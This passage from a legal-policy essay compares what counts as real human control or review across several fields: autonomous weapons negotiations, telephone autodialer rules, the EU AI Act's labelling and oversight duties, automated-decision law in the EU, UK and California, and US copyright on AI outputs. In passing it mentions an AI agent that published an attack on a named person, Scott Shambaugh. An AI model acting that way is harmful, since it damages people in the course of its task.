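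As worded, the draft does not require that any person have a veto after launch. Its measure on stopping the weapon is that states should ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it has some mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. A weapon that destroys itself after an hour seems to satisfy this even if nobody can call it back during that hour.

The draft also says that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for "their decisions with regard to LAWS". The commander in the bus example is therefore responsible for the decision to send the weapon. If that decision was careful and lawful, the commander may not be to blame, and possibly nobody is, since the draft rules out blaming the machine. The draft does require states to ensure individual accountability,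 including by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, so an investigator would at least know whose decisions to examine.

### The American objection

In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard that used either the campaigners' phrase or the draft's. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

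The Lieber Institute article sets out the American case, which is that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters: when attackers distinguish combatants from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions. On this view, a fixed standard could handicap forces whose adversaries ignore it, and no single threshold would suit every weapon and mission. Commanders, operators and the people who approve weapons are still accountable without one, and too much attention to technical control could obscure this.

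The point about thresholds is sound because a rule that suited a loitering munition over a city might make a ship's defences useless. The objection is less convincing against the 2015 conditions, which contain no such threshold. The article suggests that a rigid requirement of meaningful human control could keep operators in "constant manual mode", but Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot meets their conditions while computers do most of the work.

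The main disagreement is over the claim that people remain accountable in any case. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on these weapons, told delegates in March that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. On this view, a government cannot make an operator responsible just by declaring it. An operator who is blamed without having had control is in the position Elish called a moral crumple zone.

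Under the American alternative, an investigator looking into a mistake would also examine whether the person acted in good faith and with care, rather than whether they had enough control to affect the result. A tired soldier who approves a hundred targets an hour might meet that standard by acting in good faith and with all the care the pace allows, even though the supervision is nominal because the soldier has no real chance of catching an error.

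The Lieber Institute article concedes much of this. It warns that even under a flexible standard, oversight can become nominal when operators face too many targets. It recommends minimum review protocols, systems that are easier to explain, and stricter control for high-risk functions.

### From the draft to the September report

The negotiators revised the text several times before their mandate ended in September 2026. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged them to adopt it unchanged or strengthen it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the parts of human control the organisation wanted to keep: a responsible chain of command, the limits on scale, time, area and targets, a rule that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission, and the ability to deactivate it. The organisation also wanted "human" attached to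 both "judgment" and "control", but seems not to have got this. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate, speaking just before the report's adoption, quoted the phrase as "control and human judgment". That wording avoids the term the United States had refused.

Another dispute was over whether weapons must be predictable and explainable. The December draft did not require this, but by July the text did. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to keep the requirement, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) links it to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The link makes sense, because an attacker who can't predict what a weapon will do can't confine it to lawful targets.

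The requirement was still in dispute in the last week. On 3 September the Dutch chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that some of them did not regard the paragraph's terms as agreed concepts in the law of war, and that the new version explained what they required. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) also records a smaller change, under which states would only have to ensure that something "can be understood", because the chair considered it difficult to ensure that people understand it. The chair's summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, uses the same words about the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

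This small change in wording matters for nominal supervision. The December draft called for the weapons' capabilities and limitations to be "understood", which would rule out an operator who never opened the manual. A requirement that the weapon can be understood could be met even with such an operator.

The negotiators also dropped a restriction on targets. The ICRC objected that the July text no longer confined the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, any of which can change. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians or soldiers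 who were wounded or surrendering. Human Rights Watch also wanted to prohibit these weapons, but was willing to leave this for later negotiations.

### Who determines the target

The argument over how to define an autonomous weapon is the most relevant to attribution. Under the December draft, a weapon could still count as autonomous even if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. By September, delegates were discussing an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets".

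The chair explained this phrase for the record on 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript. It refers to targets chosen by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category, and the system works out which objects in that category to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. So a commander who picks out one column of tanks has chosen the targets, but one who orders the weapon to destroy any tank in the valley has not, even if the weapon finds the same column.

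One delegation objected to a version of this exception that also referred to the moment of engagement. According to another United Nations transcript, it argued that the essential question is who determines the target, and that the precise moment when somebody carries out that decision is secondary. On this view, if a person has chosen the target, the attack is that person's own decision even if the missile arrives much later and nobody watches it fly.

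Networks of weapons and sensors make the question harder. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) describes a network in which one sensor spots a possible target, other equipment validates it, and a weapon elsewhere fires. The equipment doing each job can change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that people may not be able to determine in advance which combination is the "weapon system". If so, it may be equally unclear in advance who its operator is.

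### What governments agreed in 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but delegations read it differently. Turkey had already stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told a preparatory meeting the following week that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, while Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced late deletions and fundamental changes.

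The next decision was up to a conference of the convention's members in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted negotiations that would produce a draft treaty in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat in charge of the topic proposed 2028 instead (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

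On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, adds that activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Under the compromise, countries have two years to suggest rules that "could be legally binding, but could also be optional", according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The detailed criteria for human control remain proposals for now, while Directive 3000.09 is in force only as the policy of one country's military.

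### The six criteria side by side

The American telephone rules are binding law, and people can sue under some of them. They require much less of the person supervising the machine than the weapons standards do. The weapons column below draws on the 2015 conditions, the directive and the Geneva text.

| Criterion | Weapons standards | Telephone rules |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review | Enough for a conscious decision, with no minimum in seconds | Makes no difference |
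| Veto | The directive requires that people can override the weapon; the December draft also accepts a weapon that disables itself | Power to interrupt a recording does not make a call live |
| Choice of content or target | Choosing the particular targets can take a weapon outside the definition, but choosing a category does not | Choosing every clip does not make a call live |
| Simultaneous tasks | Limits on the attacks each weapon can make | FTC staff objected to several calls at once, but a limit of one call does not make the call live |
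| Knowledge | The target, the weapon and the context | None |
| Named responsibility | A responsible human chain of command | A recorded message must identify who initiated the call, which can be a company |

The weapons standards and the telephone rules differ most in how they treat human choice. A commander's choice of each target can mean that a weapon is not autonomous, but a soundboard operator's similar choice of each clip does not stop a call from counting as recorded.

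The two fields are less alike on workload than they seem, because they count different things. FTC staff worried about how many conversations one agent was holding at once. The December draft limits how many attacks one weapon can make, but not how many weapons one person can supervise. One operator could be responsible for fifty weapons, each within its own limit. Only the general requirement that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects would prevent this.

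### Nuisance and answerability

The difference in purpose explains most of the table. Telephone law protects the person who answers from an unwanted intrusion. A recorded call intrudes whether the operator is paying attention or handling seven other calls, so the operator's state of mind hardly matters. Weapons standards are partly meant to keep somebody answerable for a death. A person can hardly be answerable without having known roughly what the weapon would do and decided to use it, so the standards have to cover what that person knew and intended.

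Weapons standards also protect the people who might be hit, and in this respect they are closer to telephone law. The ICRC has proposed restricting targets to objects that are military by nature and banning the targeting of people. Both rules would apply however thoughtful the operator was. They classify an attack by its target, just as the rule on recorded voices classifies a call by what the recipient hears. An outsider could check compliance from the wreckage, without having to establish what the operator was thinking.

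Telephone law's only rule about answerability requires a recorded message to identify the entity responsible for the call. That name is enough for an annoyed recipient to know whom to complain about or sue. It would be a poor substitute for a chain of command after a wrongful killing, because an organisation's name doesn't show which person made the decision.

### Moving each standard to the other field

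The telephone rules would work badly for weapons. The Ninth Circuit asked whether a person began the call. Almost every autonomous weapon would pass that test, since somebody normally launches it, but the negotiators are worried about the choices made after launch. The rule on recorded voices depends only on what reaches the recipient, however much control the operator had. It would instead put the fighter pilot's guided missile in the same class as a weapon that chose its own target, because a computer steers both.

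The autodialer test would be the most troubling telephone rule to apply to weapons, because the definition of an autonomous weapon already resembles it. The courts that accepted clicker agents treated a click as enough to show that the equipment did not dial without human intervention. The Geneva definition likewise covers weapons that attack without human intervention. Suppose an army adds a soldier who must press a button before each strike but has no information about the target and no practical way to refuse. Under a literal reading, the soldier has intervened, so the weapon may no longer count as autonomous. The general laws of war would still apply to it, but the measures written specifically for autonomous weapons might not.

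The chair's explanation is a partial answer, since a soldier who presses a button without information has not determined the target in any ordinary sense. But the explanation was about one phrase in the definition and doesn't establish how much a person must do for an intervention to count. The 2015 conditions would close the loophole because they require an informed decision, which this soldier doesn't make.

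FTC staff have tried something like the weapons standard on telephone calls. Their 2009 letter accepted soundboard calls on the assumption that agents really controlled the conversation, so the test was the quality of supervision. The staff found this hard to police because they could not see inside the call centres. A military can inspect and train its own operators and has an interest in weapons it can control, whereas a regulator that oversees thousands of telemarketers has to rely largely on complaints. In the Facebook case, the Supreme Court also refused to make judges measure degrees of automation, a task close to what the Geneva negotiators have been attempting for years.

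The weapons standard is therefore a poor way to decide which calls need consent, but it works better for the wrong price in the sales office. An operator handling eight calls at once hardly has time to make an informed and conscious decision about each sentence. An operator who was never given the price list also fails to meet the information condition, and would even with one call and plenty of time. If the company never tested how often its system misquotes prices, or never trained the operator to notice, the manager who set the workload and whoever approved the system are among the people with the most to explain. The customer who relied on the price has the same complaint in all these cases.

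## Rules that define genuine human review of texts and decisions

The weapons standards call for an informed human decision but hardly describe what a person must do to make one. Regulators of published text and of automated decisions about people have been more specific. Their rules exempt an organisation from certain duties if a human reviews its system's output, so the regulators have had to define which kinds of review count.

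Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires an organisation to label a text as artificial if it uses AI to generate or alter the text and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The organisation can leave off the label if somebody holds editorial responsibility for the publication and either a human has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled its content.

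### Which texts need a label

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain the rule's scope. A text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, so an internal company memo does not count. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. The rule covers a newspaper's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for the one user who asked for it.

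The duty to label falls on the organisation, and a journalist who uses an AI system on an employer's instructions has no separate duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). The Act doesn't apply to people who use AI in a purely personal capacity. That could exempt a hobbyist whose AI agent publishes an attack like the one on Scott Shambaugh.

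### Review, control and responsibility

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act define human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Reviewers must at least check the facts. The alternative is editorial control, in which a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance and exercises that control in practice. The editor must base the decision on substantive grounds, such as the accuracy of the information or the reliability of the sources. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the most detailed official account of what a reviewer must do.

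The definition of human review does not mention a power to reject the text. One of the Commission's examples is academic peer review, in which the reviewers know the subject but an editor usually decides whether to publish. So a reviewer apparently does not need the power to stop publication. Somebody must still hold legal responsibility for the publication, and would presumably have that power.

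Correcting spelling or grammar does not count as genuine human review, and neither does a check by another automated system. An editorial policy is not enough on its own, nor is an editor's cursory approval without engaging with the substance. A click was enough to keep a telephone system outside the autodialer rules, but a similar click would not count as review here.

If an AI system modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after the editor has signed it off, the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated again. The Commission adds that any "substantive" AI intervention after sign-off voids the exemption. Running a spell-checker is therefore probably harmless, but having a system condense the article for mobile readers may not be. The editor's approval in effect covers one version of the text, so a news site whose software rewrites its articles every hour would need someone to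 review them each time.

The other condition, editorial responsibility, means holding ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including for the review. An individual, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold it. The public should be able to easily find the responsible party's identity and contact details, for example in a website's terms or a newspaper's colophon. The American telephone rules also accept a company's name, but under those rules giving the name is enough, even if no employee of the telemarketer ever listened to the message.

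EU media law defines editorial responsibility differently, as effective control over which items a publisher selects and how it organises them, whether or not the publisher is liable for the content. The Commission wants the AI Act's term interpreted in line with this definition, though it considers the two concepts distinct. At a traditional newspaper, the same people usually have both control and legal responsibility. But a holding company that puts its name to a thousand articles a day that nobody there has seen would be legally responsible for them without having controlled them, and so would still have to label them.

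### Texts that pass and texts that fail

The European Commission gives examples on both sides. These texts need no label:

- a newspaper's AI-generated summary that the editor-in-chief has controlled
- a research centre's AI-altered blog post that has passed internal peer review
- an AI-generated safety warning that a public official approves before it goes out
- a listed company's AI-generated sustainability report that compliance staff or similar professionals have reviewed
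- an AI-supported translation that a human has reviewed

In each case, an identifiable person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility. The examples that fail include a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without deliberate review, and a self-published AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed. In another, a second AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles, and a human editor then does only a superficial grammar check.

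These results don't depend on who wrote the text. Even if an AI system wrote every word of the safety warning, the official's approval makes a label unnecessary. Somebody who gives an AI system a detailed outline but publishes the text unread gets no exemption for the outline, although such contributions matter more in copyright law.

The guidelines require review before publication but set no minimum time for it. An official approving a flood warning may have only a few minutes, and the guidelines don't specify how much fact-checking is enough in an emergency.

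It is not obvious why human review should remove the need for a label. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), labels are meant to inform people of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. An editor's review does not change that origin. The exemption makes more sense if the publisher, by reviewing the text and accepting responsibility for it, has adopted it as its own statement. Readers can then hold the publisher to it, as they could if an employee had written it. The Commission does not put it this way, but of the rules discussed so far, this one comes closest to treating a machine's words as a person's own because of how that person supervised them.

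### What the Code of Practice adds

Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that independent experts drew up the Code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. Media companies already subject to editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories commit to a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the measures and staff devoted to review.

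The European Commission's Code does not require signatories to document the review of each text, though they may record how they used AI or what the review involved. The Code also protects editorial independence and journalists' sources, which may be one reason it does not require this documentation.

Signing the Code has practical advantages. The Commission and its AI Board, made up of national representatives, have assessed the Code as adequate, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Authorities will therefore focus on whether signatories follow it. Organisations that haven't signed must show by other means that they comply and can expect more requests for information.

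The Code doesn't fit well with the guidelines. The guidelines require someone to have examined the text, so a policy alone is not enough. But an inspector at a signatory's office will mainly find the policy, a contact name and a description of the staff. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, so a publisher that ignores its own policy is still breaking the law, though the inspector may have trouble proving it.

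### Solely automated decisions in the EU

The problem of token reviewers arose earlier in rules on automated decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it.

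If a human takes part before the decision, it is not solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. A person affected by an automated decision may also ask for a human to review it afterwards. Organisations must generally offer this review, among other safeguards, when they rely on the exceptions for contracts and consent. The review can correct a decision, but it doesn't make the original decision a human one.

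The article doesn't define "solely". In a 2019 post, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators. The ICO wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. They have to weigh it up and interpret it, and they need real influence on the decision and the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

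In 2023 the Court of Justice considered a case in which two organisations shared the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks and other companies scores that give the probability that a person will repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant known in the case as OQ after receiving a SCHUFA score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency would explain only the general method. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

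In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that people would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score as part of a decision, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

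In this ruling, the Court attributed the decision to the company whose software largely determined the result, although the bank formally made it. A bank clerk's involvement does not change this if the clerk nearly always follows the score. The Court did not settle how strong the reliance must be. Reliance in "almost all cases" was enough, but a bank that departs from a fifth of the scores could argue that it makes its own decisions.

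### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations that determine whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases.

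*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) reports that these provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. They also made it easier to make decisions without a human. Organisations may automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

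The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The power to veto decisions would apparently be enough, even if the supervisor never reviewed a case.

For everyone else, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance updated on 31 March, explains what meaningful involvement requires. The human should:

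- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision, while somebody can still change it. Organisations should keep a record of how the human took part. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts the warning as the manager's decision.

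People who design a system are not meaningfully involved in its later decisions, because they finish their work before any particular case arises. But the ICO treats simple rules differently. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, a human made the decision and the machine only applies it. The Geneva distinction between choosing particular targets and choosing only a category is similar. A decision made in advance can remain a person's own if the machine applies it without evaluating anything.

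A report the ICO published the same day shows how it applies the test. The ICO had examined recruitment at more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026). Most of them thought their software merely supported human decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, describes a tool that scores candidates red, amber or green and shows the hiring manager their answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

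The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. A green candidate can still receive a human decision if the manager weighs up their answers. The same manager, using the same software, can therefore supervise some outputs genuinely and others only nominally. We can't tell which are which from the manager's job title or powers, because the manager has the same authority over both.

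The guidance is not yet settled. Edwin Coe's *AI and Recruitment* expected a final version later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

### California's definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has written a shorter test. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of human involvement, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

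Earlier drafts of the definition were much broader. In 2023 the CPPA proposed covering any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", and a later version covered systems whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, according to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November*. One objection in the comments the CPPA published was that the statute gave the agency no power to regulate human decisions simply because technology had informed them. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after widespread criticism.

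The final version gives less weight than the SCHUFA judgment to how closely people follow a score. A loan officer might understand the score, analyse the rest of the file and have authority to depart from the score, yet still follow it 98 times in 100. In California this seems to be human involvement, because the test concerns what the officer does with each file. In the EU, where the Court of Justice looked at the score's influence on the results, the bank may still be drawing strongly on the score, so the company that produced it may have made an automated decision.

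The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations in September 2025. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They must notify consumers and, subject to exceptions, let them opt out. The National Law Review reports that a business whose human reviewer fails the test must describe that person's role in the notice.

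### Article 14 and the design of oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a duty in itself, whereas the rules so far release an organisation from a duty if a human has done enough. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 also requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

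Most of this is compatible with a human on the loop, but Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a regulation that took effect on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

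Even when Article 14 applies, it will not determine whose decision an output is, because a provider can build a well-designed override button that overseers never use. If the system makes significant decisions about people, the GDPR's separate test will still determine whether those decisions are solely automated.

### The tests compared

The columns on text, the GDPR and the UK include official guidance as well as the law. The last column combines Article 14 with organisations' duties under Article 26.

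| | Published text (EU) | GDPR Article 22 | UK | California | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Relevant knowledge and professional judgement | Competence to go against the recommendation | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Understands the system's capacities and limits |
| Information | Enough to check the facts | The relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information | Enough to interpret the output |
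| Authority | An editor can approve, alter or reject | Can depart from the recommendation | Can alter the decision | Can make or change the decision | Can override the output or stop the system |
| Actual engagement | Deliberate examination of the substance | Weighs up the recommendation | Active review of every decision | Reviews and analyses the output | The design must make it possible |
| Timing | Before publication, and after any substantive AI change | Before the decision | Before the decision takes effect | Not specified separately | While the system is in use |
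| Named person | Yes, can be a company; contact details public | No | No, but keep a record of the human's part | No | The organisation assigns overseers but need not publish their names |

Regulators agree most closely on the authority and competence reviewers need. None of the tests sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per reviewer, although several would be hard to satisfy at high speed. Only the rule on text requires a responsible party to be publicly identified. The reader of an unlabelled article should therefore be able to find the publisher responsible for it, but a rejected job applicant in the UK can receive a human decision without learning who made it.

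### Whether regulators can check attention

Most of these tests depend on whether a person actually engaged with an output, which a regulator can't observe directly. It can inspect policies, training records and job descriptions, but these may all be in order even if reviewers approve everything without reading it. Participants in an ICO roundtable on recruitment tools said that a key challenge was ensuring and demonstrating that human involvement was more than a token.

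One reply is that inattention leaves a pattern in the results. In 2019, the ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Their decisions may in effect be solely automated. It is sensible to require both conditions, because agreement alone is weak evidence of inattention when even a good reviewer would agree with an accurate system nearly all the time.

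A record of agreement is stronger evidence of poor review when the system is often wrong. If the system makes *N* decisions with an error rate of *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, the reviewer should correct about *N* × *e* × *d* decisions. With 1,000 decisions, a 5% error rate and a reviewer who catches half the errors, we should expect about 25 corrections, so finding none would be very suspicious. If the system is wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewer would make about one correction in every 2,000, and finding none would be weak evidence either way. The regulator therefore needs an independent estimate of the error rate, perhaps from experts who recheck a sample. Reviewers who know that their corrections are being counted could change a few decisions at random to appear to be reviewing them.

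Regulators can also look for conditions that make attention impossible. Suppose a website publishes 320 AI-generated articles a day and its two editors each work eight hours. Even without breaks, they have only three minutes to read each article and check its facts. An inspector could calculate this from the number of articles and the overview of staff that the Code requires. This method exposes only the worst cases, since an editor with an hour for each article may still not read it. Experiments on automation bias and records of actual review times provide other evidence.

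The law can also make it less attractive to pretend that a human reviewed something, by allowing open automation instead of banning it completely. UK employers no longer have to claim that a human rejected each candidate, because they can usually automate the rejections openly and apply the safeguards. Publishers can likewise label an article and skip the review. Employers and publishers still have some reason to pretend, because applicants may contest decisions they know to be automated and readers may distrust labelled articles.

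Editorial responsibility could also motivate publishers to supervise their reviewers without much help from a regulator, because a publisher that must answer for an article has a reason to make sure someone reads it. The incentive is weaker if a company holds the responsibility and expects the occasional claim to cost less than a team of editors. The reviewer may also have little personally at stake, since the fines under the AI Act fall on the organisation.

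These replies work better for large numbers of outputs than for single ones. A regulator can compare how managers treat red and green candidates across thousands of job applications. A reader who suspects that nobody checked one article has much less evidence. The Code doesn't require a record of that article's review, and an editor who skimmed it for ten seconds can claim to have studied it. The reader can still complain to the publisher, which is responsible for the article whether or not anyone read it.

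## Copyright rulings on prompting, selecting and editing

Under American copyright law, checking and approving an AI-written article does not make an editor its author, although the same review can exempt the article from labelling under the AI Act. Copyright depends on who determined the expression, meaning the particular words, lines or sounds that convey an idea. This makes it the strictest legal test of authorship, and a supervisor with plenty of time, full knowledge and an absolute veto can still own no copyright in the output.

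The rule is older than AI. In 1989 the Supreme Court described an author as "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". A year later, an appeals court held that a builder did not become an author by giving a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approving the finished drawings.

An author can still leave the physical work to others. In a 1991 case, a plaintiff who had told a printer in detail how to combine a set of maps could be the author, because the printer's part was "rote or mechanical transcription". In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed the subject, chosen the costume and arranged the light. The difficulty with AI is deciding whether the system is more like the printer and the camera or more like the contractor who drew the plans.

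### Why a prompt is not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025) relies on these cases. It concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make a user the author of the output, because a prompt conveys an idea and the system determines how to express it. A creative prompt may have its own copyright, but that copyright doesn't extend to the resulting picture.

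To illustrate the point, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified the weather, lighting and framing. The picture included the cat and the pipe but left out the highly detailed wood the Office had requested. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

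Some commenters thought detailed prompts should be enough. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that people are authors if their instructions are so detailed that the output reflects their original conception. The Office did not accept this for current systems, but it accepted that a system could someday give users so much control that its own contribution became mechanical, which might call for a different conclusion. It also noted that some systems rewrite the user's prompt before acting on it, which reduces the user's control. Its conclusion therefore depends partly on how image generators worked in January 2025.

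### Why hundreds of prompts are not enough either

The effort of revising a prompt many times doesn't earn a copyright, because the Supreme Court rejected that "sweat of the brow" theory in 1991. The U.S. Copyright Office compared each new prompt to another roll of the dice, because it gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them.

A publishers' association argued that a user who keeps prompting until the picture is right is like a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The Authors Guild preferred to compare repeated prompting to a roulette wheel. The painter comparison fails if each prompt replaces the whole picture, because a painter's dab leaves the rest of the canvas alone. The comparison works much better if the system changes only what the user asks it to change.

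Another theory is that users become authors by adopting a result they didn't plan. It comes from a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the court suggested that an engraver startled by thunder could adopt the resulting slip and copyright it. The Office answered that adoption is not enough by itself. Professor Daniel Gervais had given the example of someone who goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one. Unlike the engraver, who made the slip, the visitor only had the idea and chose a picture that someone else had made.

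Randomness alone does not rule out a copyright claim. Jackson Pollock could not predict exactly where the paint would land, but he chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his body.

### Selecting, arranging and editing

The Office agreed with commenters that picking a single output is not a creative act. But a person who creatively selects and arranges several AI-generated pictures can own the arrangement. Combining only two or three elements is generally not enough. Kristina Kashtanova made the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* with images from Midjourney, an image generator, using what Kashtanova described as hundreds or thousands of prompts. The Office registered Kashtanova's text and the arrangement of text and images, but not the images themselves.

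A rough calculation supports this distinction. Picking one image out of 600 takes at most ten yes-or-no answers, since ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Choosing 30 of the 600 and putting them in order takes about 276, so the person arranging the book determines much more of the result. The Office does not count this way, however, and copyright requires only slight creativity, so a low count does not by itself rule out protection.

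Users who put their own work into an AI system keep their rights in whatever parts of it remain visible in the output. Kashtanova also drew a masked face with roses and had an AI system turn it into a realistic picture. The Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the output, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. It refused to register another picture, *Suryast*. The applicant had supplied a photograph and told the software to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and the output did not clearly show the original photograph.

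Similarly, a person who creatively edits an AI-generated picture or text owns the changes but not the underlying material. This rule can be hard to apply to prose. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, counsel for a writer named Shupe told the Office that Shupe had adjusted almost every line of a text from ChatGPT. Separating her wording from ChatGPT's would mean comparing the drafts sentence by sentence.

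The Office was more favorable toward tools that let users select part of a picture and regenerate it. In Midjourney's example, a user marks a region of a meadow scene and replaces a trail with a stream. The Office thought such tools could give users control over individual elements, so that some of the results would qualify for copyright. The legal scholar Edward Lee welcomed this conclusion in *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), but disagreed that selecting and editing in this way can be separated from repeated prompting.

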